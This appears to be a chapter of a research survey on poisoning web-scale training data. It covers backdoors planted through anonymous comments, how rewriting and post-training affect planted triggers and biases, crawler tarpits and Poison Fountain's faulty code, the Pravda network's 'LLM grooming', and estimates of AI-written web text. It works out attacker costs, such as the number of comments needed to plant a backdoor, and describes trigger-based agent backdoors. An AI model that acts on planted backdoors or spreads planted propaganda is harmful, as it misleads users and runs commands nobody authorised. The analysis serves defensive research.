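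Some crawlers run the code, so the team loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 76 percent of them held a separate embedded page whose contents the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser, only from Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that publishers place themselves. These are ordinary page text, so extraction would presumably keep them, but an attacker would have to deal with each publisher separately.

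### More than all of Wikipedia?

Graf and colleagues point out that even a rate of 0.13 percent would affect more documents than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

The 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067 percent is a share of the documents that remain after filtering. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion crawled documents, and 0.13 percent of those is about 330 million. Deduplication removed about three quarters of the documents that had passed Olmo's rules and language filter. If it removed the same share of these 330 million, about 83 million would remain, or 0.85 percent of the 9.8 billion documents remaining. That is roughly a dozen times Wikipedia's 0.067 percent, so the paper's comparison understates the difference.

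In other respects, the comparison greatly overstates what an attacker could do, because it assumes they have posted on every page with comments in every crawl the corpus draws on. Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl alone, with 2.10 billion pages, would contain about 71 million such pages.

Many of those pages also require a login. In the paper's breakdown by comment platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, accepted posts without an account. Counting only these would cut the rate from 0.13 to 0.03 percent. The breakdown can't come from the same sample as the 3.4 percent, because it has twice as many pages with comments as that sample has pages in total, so both shares are somewhat uncertain.

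To avoid harming live sites, the researchers posted only on private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85 percent of the pages with comments. They used the default settings, which allow anonymous comments, and the text came through extraction intact. The formula doesn't account for the chance that, on a real site, a spam filter might block the comment or a moderator might delete it before the crawler arrives.

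An attacker doesn't need to match Wikipedia, though. If 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor, a rate of 0.13 percent means trying about 190,000 crawled pages, but nearly all of those have no comments. On a page with comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent. About 6,300 posted comments would therefore be enough if all of them stayed up and the crawler returned to every page. Automated posting could easily produce that many.

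It is less clear whether 250 comments would work as well as 250 documents. A 38-word comment has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Those documents also contained long runs of random text, whereas Graf's team measured survival with fluent questions and answers.

### When a model rewrites the page

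Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
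| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% (trigger only) |
| Claim that one company or product is better | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroys odd strings, such as backdoor triggers, but mostly keeps meaning. In the third row, the harmful answer survived in 70 percent of pages, though without the trigger it is no longer a backdoor. A one-sided claim is ordinary prose, so a model that paraphrases faithfully will repeat it.

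Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors with strange triggers but poorly against propaganda. The rewritten text also has to replace the original page, because a builder who trains on both versions keeps the poison. Graf's team did not test a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted in an agent, where ordinary prose states the rule. Rewriting would probably remove such a backdoor less reliably than it removes gibberish.

 

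### Does the poison change the model?

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text, using about 40 training tokens per parameter. The poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival in each of three pairs: two carmakers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with one-sided answers, trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing.

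The test compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison preferred the attacker's choice 51 to 57 percent of the time across both stages of training. The table shows how much poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised that figure, before and after post-training on clean conversations and safety examples. The token counts and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

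| Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 10 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before post-training, the shift is about the same at every model size. The two largest models lose more than 85 percent of it during post-training, and what remains is hard to tell from noise. For the largest model, the remaining shift was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poison rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent, so a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference.

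Before post-training, the results at lower rates fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. The smallest model at a rate of 0.01 percent was trained on 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The largest at 0.001 percent was trained on 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. With ten times as much poison each, they shifted by 18.6 and 18.7 points. The effects within each pair nearly match, even though the share of poison differs by a factor of 10 and model size by a factor of 20.

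Those 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 surviving comments of 50 tokens each. If each comment has a 4 percent chance of surviving, an attacker would have to post about 260,000. Post-training then removes most of the resulting bias.

### What post-training removes

Other planted behaviours survived much better. The table compares Graf's result with those of Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. In every case, 0.1 percent of the training tokens were poisoned and the post-training was clean.

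| Study | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Form of the poison | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Gibberish | Yes | Conversations | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Zhang | Repeating the prompt | Yes | Conversations | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Zhang | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Conversations | No measurable loss of safety |
| Zhang | Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Conversations | Survived |
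| Graf | Favouring a company | No | Short questions and answers | Mostly gone in larger models |
| Hu | Running a command | Yes | Prose | Survived, 92.7% |
| Hu | Running a command | Yes | Conversations | Mostly gone, 3.2% |

The figures from Hu's team are for its largest model with the file-path trigger. A request counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command.

The obvious difference between the agent backdoor and the company bias is that the backdoor has a trigger. The trigger never appears in clean post-training, whereas a general bias is exposed to every clean conversation about similar questions. But a trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for a behaviour to survive post-training, since Zhang's product bias survived without one and two of the behaviours with triggers faded.

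Hu and colleagues suggest that the form of the poison matters. They think an imitation conversation teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while prose that states the rule as a fact teaches something closer to a belief, which the model can act on in formats the poison didn't include. This explanation fits their own two results well, and Graf's poison also consisted of questions and answers, but it doesn't explain why Zhang's product bias survived.

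Variety may account for part of that. Hu's team generated its prose from 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each, and 50 document styles. Zhang's team used 100 comparisons with 40 training questions each. Graf's team had only 40 short passages per experiment, so filling 52 million tokens would mean repeating each passage about 26,000 times. A model could memorize much of that text without acquiring a robust preference. But variety alone isn't enough, since Hu's imitation conversations were also varied and their effects mostly faded.

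The content of post-training probably matters too. Safety training directly discourages complying with harmful requests, and training on conversations changes how a model answers questions, which Graf's test measures. But in Hu's experiments, clean post-training taught the model to write commands, the skill the backdoor needed.

The studies also found opposite effects of model size, with larger models keeping less of the bias in Graf's experiments but more of the backdoor in Hu's. Neither trend can safely be extended to models hundreds of times larger. Researchers could separate these explanations by planting both behaviours in the same model, with equally varied poison, and giving it one course of post-training. Until then, builders can't count on post-training to remove the effects of poisoned data.

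### Separating, weighing and comparing

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the curation pipeline, none of which they tested. The simplest is to separate comments from the rest of the page during extraction, then drop them or filter them separately. Tools for this already exist. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the extraction program used for Olmo 3, has a documented setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, was extracted with a different program with comments switched off.

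Dropping comments removes useful text from pages where the discussion matters most, such as a forum thread in which the third reply solves the problem. Filtering comments separately from the article would keep some of this text, and a good article wouldn't help a bad comment pass. But the filter still wouldn't distinguish a fluent false claim from any other comment.

The second proposal is to give less weight to pages that strangers can edit, especially without an account. By the paper's figures, pages that accept anonymous comments make up only about 0.8 percent of the crawl (23 percent of 3.4 percent), so a builder could drop them all and lose little text. Requiring an account gives only weak protection, since attackers can register too. Site owners can help by limiting how fast people post and moderating comments. Because so many sites run on WordPress, a change to its defaults could protect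 a large share of them.

The third is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. Current ways of removing duplicates can make this harder. When Olmo's makers found near-duplicates, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. A page with one new comment is nearly identical to its older copy, so this rule would tend to keep the version with the comment. A builder can remove duplicates without losing the history. *RefinedGAW* reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts, but kept the dates and addresses of each and linked different versions from the same address.

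Honest readers add comments too, so a change in a page between crawls is only a reason to look more closely. Many pages also have no earlier copy to compare against, because each crawl includes many new addresses.

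## Sabotage and propaganda aimed at AI crawlers

Graf and colleagues planted their comments only on private copies of web pages, but other people have targeted AI crawlers on the live web. Some website owners feed crawlers nonsense, either to keep them busy or to damage the models that train on it. A network of pro-Russian sites publishes millions of articles that may be meant more for chatbots than for people.

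### Endless mazes and faulty code

In January 2025, a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released Nepenthes, a tarpit named after a carnivorous plant. It answers a crawler with generated pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. A Markov generator writes the text by picking each word from those that followed the preceding words in some sample text, so short phrases sound normal but whole sentences make no sense. Site owners can use Nepenthes to hide their real pages or to waste the crawler's time. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B reported millions of visits from bots and said one motive was anger at the direction of the internet. Stories of crawlers swamping websites had also played a part. For example, Anthropic's crawler had hit the repair company iFixit's website more than a million times in a day.

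The software developer Gergely Nagy had a more practical reason. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he said that AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth. He wrote his own tarpit, Iocaine, and said that bot traffic to his site fell by about 94 percent. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested Iocaine's effect on a crawler by running the tarpit locally. The crawler finished an ordinary site of similar design after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, it stopped only at the test's limit of 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still to visit.

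Poison Fountain, which went public in January 2026, works only if its text reaches a training corpus, whereas a tarpit can succeed without that. Website owners set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to the project's feed, which generates a new document each time. Most of the documents look like technical documentation or source code, and many contain deliberate errors. In a statement quoted in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the project agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says it wants to damage machine intelligence. An anonymous member argued that regulation can't stop a technology that is already everywhere. According to Red Hot Cyber, which cites *The Register*, five people run the project, some of whom work for major American AI companies, and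 they took the idea largely from the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues.

The project's following seems small. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, and announced 11 new versions of the generator there between February and June 2026. *Anti-AI in the Wild* covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. Of these, 3,312 proposed or discussed concrete action against AI, but only 151 of those were about data poisoning. Far more were about tools that alter images to protect artists' work.

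The 25 did not include r/poisonai, a much larger community with about 46,000 followers by August 2026. Its members post absurd news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026), a Reddit spokesperson said the company had taken no action against the group because it is "clearly satire".

### What Common Crawl stored

*Anti-AI in the Wild* examined whether any of this text reaches training data. The study collected addresses that Reddit users had mentioned, including eight public pages that people had described as serving generated text. It looked up those eight in Common Crawl's index for January to June 2026 and downloaded every stored page to check its contents.

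| Address | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five others | 0 | 0 |

If the six crawls were all about as large as June's, these 704 captures make up roughly one page in 18 million. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers excluded these documents from the main count because no post in their data had disclosed the sites' addresses.

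All the captured pages came from sites that the tools' own developers run. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list had no record in Common Crawl. The true total could be higher, because a site that forwards requests to the feed serves the poison under its own address. The feed also never repeats itself, so researchers can't find other poisoned pages by searching for known text.

### What the filters kept

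The researchers then rebuilt four public curation pipelines, one for code and three for text (those of FineWeb, DCLM and the older web corpus C4). They ran freshly generated output and the archived pages through the pipelines, along with some genuine text for comparison. The table shows the share of documents each pipeline kept.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, text only | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
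| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, pages archived by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary crawled pages. That comparison overstates how well the poison passes the filters, since only 28 percent of the crawled pages were in English. The comparison with genuine documentation in the last row is more informative. DCLM's pipeline removed nearly all of both, and C4's kept about half of each. The filters were responding to the type of document, and the errors in Poison Fountain's text made no visible difference.

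The low rates don't apply to every tarpit either. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1 percent of the archived pages from the blogger's homemade tarpit, although they were also nonsense. The researchers traced the difference to the pages' format.

The team also searched FineWeb itself, because finding a page in a real corpus is stronger evidence than getting it through a rebuilt pipeline. The released version they searched uses crawls up to June 2025, which is late enough to include Nepenthes pages but too early for Poison Fountain. They scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. One sentence on the page jumbled together a baseball team, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

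Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those two crawls. At the rebuilt pipeline's 3.0 percent survival rate, about 1.1 of them should have survived, which is consistent with the one that was found. But one page is too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a true rate of 1 or 8 percent could easily have produced the same result.

### Why faulty code gets through

The results for code are more worrying. Three people checked a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found at least one defect in 68.0 percent of them, and in 66.5 percent of the code alone. The rebuilt pipeline for StarCoder2, an open programming model, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary GitHub files. Of the checked files it kept, 65.2 percent were defective, almost the same proportion as before filtering.

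The pipeline checks the form of a file, and 99.7 percent of Poison Fountain's code is syntactically valid. In one example, two cases are swapped, so the program writes an empty value when it has data and tries to write the data when it has none. A filter could catch this only by running the program against a suitable test or by working out what the code is for. A simpler check for references to nonexistent software components wouldn't help much, because Poison Fountain's code had fewer unresolved references than genuine code did.

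Asking a language model to find the errors didn't work well in this study. Six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three people agreed with one another at 0.92.

Quality classifiers can favour such text. DCLM's classifier put 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of genuine English pages from the crawl. In the full DCLM pipeline, simpler rules remove most of this prose. A builder who relaxes those rules to keep more technical pages, as Reflection did for Beam, would rely more on the classifier.

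The figures for code have two limitations. The human checkers examined only Poison Fountain's output, so there is no comparable defect rate for ordinary GitHub code, which also has plenty of bugs. The StarCoder2 pipeline also takes its files from public repositories, whereas Poison Fountain serves its code on web pages. The 93.6 percent figure therefore applies only if somebody uploads the code to a repository, and at least one other tool already automates such uploads.

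The study that inspired Poison Fountain also probably doesn't justify the project's confidence. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents because each taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated errors. They are probably more like randomly corrupted text, where the damage depends on the share of the corpus, and one page in 18 million is negligible. Faulty code might still teach a model to be careless in general, which would take fewer examples. *Anti-AI in the Wild* can't settle this, because it didn't train any models on the output.

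### Trained on it, or found by searching

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature showed users a false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The story had started as a joke on r/poisonai. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the answer to "poisoned training or input data", but those two causes are very different problems for a corpus builder.

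A chatbot can learn a false claim in training, and the claim then stays in the model's parameters until developers retrain it. It can also pick up a false claim by searching the web when a user asks a question and summarising the results. The DuckDuckGo case was probably of the second kind. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, and DuckDuckGo, which fixed the result, said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The supposed deaths were also less than three weeks old, and developers rarely release a model that soon after collecting its training data.

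Most reported cases of "poisoning" involve web content that chatbots find through search after training, so choosing pretraining sources well does little to prevent them. In one case, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported this in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, although that title describes a different mechanism. Businesses also plant material for chatbots to pick up. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum banned new posts about peptides because sellers were doing this there.

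### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. The sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. They mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios noted in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reports that one site gets fewer than 1,000 visits a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's real audience was probably AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

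For a March 2025 report, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 percent of their answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear answer in the rest. The headline of Meduza's article, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), presents this as a finding about training data, but the passage the article quotes from the report refers to chatbots' "retrieved data".

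Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim, 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. Even if all 21 bad answers had been to those five, the rate for them would be 13 percent, so NewsGuard's choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. The two studies also tested different chatbots, and developers had had several weeks to respond to NewsGuard's widely publicised report. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording some of them to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged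 as false. The last criticism seems to conflict with the fact that NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately. Their own 5 percent figure is also uncertain, because a different set of 13 questions could give quite a different result.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to what they call data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about particular biological laboratories in Armenia or Ukraine. None of the 96 answers about well-known, widely debunked claims contained one. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully influenced the models' training, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

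This is good evidence against a broad effect, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects is filling data voids, whether or not it means to, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such voids artificially. Neither study separates what the chatbots had learned in training from what they found by searching. Researchers could do so by asking the same questions with search switched off. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, now defines grooming as publishing material so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which mainly describes search.

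Data voids also matter for pretraining. Reliable news outlets block OpenAI's training crawler far more often than unreliable ones do, so developers who honor those blocks will have more topics in their corpus that only unreliable sources cover.

Builders can block 150 known domains much more easily than they can find hostile comments scattered over millions of pages. But the claims also appear on the sites that Pravda copies from, and they spread beyond the network. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found links to the network in Wikipedia's source references. Blocking the domains would not remove a claim that an editor has worked into a Wikipedia article.

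### No production model is known to have been harmed

As of December 2026, none of these campaigns is publicly known to have harmed a production model through pretraining. The best evidence that any of their content entered a corpus is the single page in FineWeb, and one page of nonsense among hundreds of millions of documents would have no noticeable effect.

The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because most AI companies publish neither their training data nor what their crawlers collect, and a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. The tools are also recent. Olmo 3's web text ends before Nepenthes was released, and Poison Fountain's output could only reach models trained on text from the past year or so.

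### The argument over sabotage

Supporters of sabotage have several aims, and the evidence is more favourable to some than to others. The most modest aim is self-defence. A tarpit immediately relieves a site owner's overloaded server, as it did for Nagy, whether or not it harms any model.

Others see poisoning as a protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026), a reprinted essay, places it in the tradition of civil disobedience and of workers who sabotaged their employers' business, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion thread about the project, one commenter suggested that poison could work like copy protection, so that companies that pay get good data and those that take it without asking get bad data. Another replied that the project's statement reads as opposition to AI itself. A third argued that making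 AI worse for a while would buy time to stop it. That would require poisoning to do real damage to leading models, and so far there is no sign that it has.

Critics doubt that poisoning AI training data is effective or just. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems but finds it hard to call this resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, since the first people to suffer if Poison Fountain worked would be those who used a model's faulty code.

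Crawlers also collect data for purposes other than training commercial models. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt, acknowledges that AI bots can knock websites offline but notes that archives, journalists and researchers also depend on automated access. Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, is the only crawler known to have stored this material, though perhaps only because it publishes its records. A site owner could list the maze as off-limits in robots.txt, so that only bots that ignore the file would enter. But the public Nepenthes maze is open to crawlers by default, and Poison Fountain's feed returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt.

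## How much of the crawlable web is now written by AI

Sabotage tools account for perhaps one page in 18 million in Common Crawl's recent archives. Ordinary AI text, which people publish for their own reasons, is far more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that a language model had written or edited text on 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026. They excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) because detectors are unreliable on short passages, which left about 58 percent of the pages in the archives.

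### Five million pages, sorted by links

The study covers 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. A simple random sample would contain few pages from the web's most prominent sites. The researchers therefore ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site highly when many other high-scoring sites link to it, and divided the ranking into six tiers. They sampled 20,000 sites per crawl, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and weighted the results by each tier's real share of pages.

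The share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working back from these rates, it was about 2 percent in February 2023 and 11 percent in January 2025. It varies a lot between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Best-linked sites (such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive) | 11.6% |
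| Least-linked sites (small businesses, local clubs, personal pages) | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Language, length and domain type don't explain the gap between the tiers. After adjusting for all three, the researchers still found 11.1 percent in the top tier and 26.7 percent in the bottom tier.

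These figures measure the share of pages that contain some AI text, not the share of the web that AI wrote. A page counts whether a chatbot wrote all of it or only tidied the grammar of something a person wrote, and the study doesn't separate the two. In one test, the main detector flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. However, long pages contain AI text more often and supply more tokens, so pages with some AI text probably hold more than 24 percent of the crawl's tokens.

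These figures are also shares of crawled pages before any filtering. Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained partly on conversations with chatbots as examples of "good" text, so it may well score AI-written pages higher and raise their share in the finished corpus.

### From flagged pages to a true share

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, the detector flags

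$$\text{flagged share} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 10 percent of pages. The true share is then

$$p = \frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.85} \approx 5.9\%$$

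Out of 10,000 pages, about 588 are AI-written, and the detector flags 529 of them. It also flags 471 of the 9,412 human-written pages, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

The result depends on the detector's specificity. If specificity were 98 percent instead of 95, the same 10 percent of pages flagged would mean a true AI share of 9.1 percent. At 90 percent specificity, it would mean no AI text at all. Low sensitivity can make the true share higher than the flagged share. If a detector catches only 36 percent of AI pages, has 99 percent specificity and flags 7 percent of pages, the true share is 17 percent.

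Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and error rates that vary by language and type of page. To measure false alarms, they ran the detectors on crawls from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. They set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1 percent of the human texts in a standard test set, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the old web pages in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A newer commercial detector from the same company flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors rather than early AI text.

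Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written. The researchers instead used test collections, where Open Pangram caught 72.5 percent of fully AI-written English texts but only 36.3 percent of those in other languages.

### How firm the 24 percent is

The study gives a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent, which is surely too narrow. The calculation assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Fifteen versions that share this assumption gave between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. A version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial that let the false-alarm rate keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, because the calculation can't separate a rise in AI text from a rise in false alarms.

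The second detector, Binoculars, was meant as an independent check but did little better than chance on real web pages. It flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. The researchers ran the commercial detector only on old pages, so the estimate of the current level depends mostly on Open Pangram. The comparisons between kinds of site are more reliable, because all fifteen versions ranked the least-linked tier of sites highest and .edu and .gov lowest among domain types.

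### Why other counts give 10 and 50 percent

Two other widely reported figures also come from Common Crawl:

| Study | Pages counted | Counted as AI if | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters | AI wrote or edited text | 23.6% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | Detector score of 0.2 or more out of 1 | 10% |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Mostly AI-written | 49.9% |

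In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI in 10 percent of English pages from July 2026. The other study's comparable figure, for English-only pages, is 32.8 percent, more than three times as high, even though both teams used Open Pangram.

Short pages explain part of the gap between the 32.8 and 10 percent estimates. If no page under 500 characters contained AI text, and 58 percent of English pages were longer than that, the 32.8 percent would become about 19 percent of all English pages. The method behind Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* explains some of the rest. The study ran the detector on each page's whole text, including menus, and didn't correct for the detector's errors. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-alarm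 rate and a sensitivity of 72.5 percent, correcting for errors would raise the study's estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages if they included short pages and didn't extract the main text. They say this range brackets the 10 percent figure, but 10 percent falls below it. The remaining difference may come from the detector threshold each team chose.

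Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* measures new articles instead of everything online. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 dated English articles and averaged the verdicts of three commercial detectors. Articles written mostly by AI made up 35.9 percent of those published a year after ChatGPT's release, 48 percent after two years, and about half in every quarter since early 2025. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of older articles. They also missed fewer than 2 percent of AI articles on average, but those test articles were unedited model output.

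Restricting the count to recent pages brings the other estimates closer to this one. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35 percent of the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date, and those pages aren't a random sample.

AI's overall share of the web can keep rising even while its share of new articles has plateaued, because every month adds new pages to an archive full of old ones. But Visokay and colleagues found that the overall growth is speeding up, which a steady half of new pages would not by itself explain. AI may be spreading faster on pages that aren't articles, such as product listings, or owners may be using it to rewrite old pages. A change in the detectors' error rates could also produce some of the apparent acceleration.

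### Using only old crawls

A builder who wants to avoid nearly all AI text can use only crawls from before late 2022. That may still leave enough text. Of the 71 crawls in the study, 35 predate ChatGPT, and Common Crawl's archive starts eleven years before the first of them. Old crawls are also safer from poisoning, because nobody can add a page to them now.

By December 2026, a model trained only on text from before December 2022 would lack knowledge of four years of events, research, laws and software. It could search the web when a user asks about something recent, but that would expose it to the kind of planted material that chatbots picked up from the Pravda network.

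A later cut-off adds newer knowledge but also lets in more AI text. Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of 2024, when about 11 percent of crawled pages contained AI text. To show that a page predates the cut-off, the crawl date is more reliable than the date on the page, because most pages have no date and a site owner can change one. A builder could also use old crawls for general text and add newer material only from individually checked sources.

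### Filtering with a detector

Open Pangram has a measured sensitivity of 72.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent. At those rates, filtering a million English-only pages, 328,000 of them with AI text, would remove roughly 238,000 AI pages and 30,000 human ones. AI text would remain on about 12 percent of the pages left, down from 33 percent.

On pages that mix English with another language, the same filter would remove more human pages than AI pages, about 227,000 compared with 146,000 out of a million. On pages without English, it would miss nearly two thirds of the AI text.

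The detector also makes more mistakes on the sites a builder would most like to keep. Among English pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 7.9 percent on the best-linked sites and 2.7 percent on the least-linked. Because it also flags AI-edited text, filtering with it would discard the farmer's account of lambing along with pages written entirely by AI.

Running the detector on a full pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute but is possible. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 pages a second. At that speed, one copy of the detector would need about ten years to process the 9.8 billion documents that Olmo's makers had left after deduplication, and a thousand copies would need about four days.

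### Preferring well-linked or institutional sites

A builder can choose sites by their links without an AI-text detector, but dropping the two least-linked tiers would remove 70.5 percent of the pages and still leave AI text on roughly one in six of the rest. In the other four tiers, the share of AI text has risen by about 16 percentage points since December 2021.

The lost pages would include much of what people write about hobbies, local life and small trades, the kind of text that Comma probably lacked. Ostendorff's crawler simulations also showed that links are not a good guide to quality. Some of the most-linked sites are platforms such as Wix, where the number of links to the site is little help in judging who wrote a given page.

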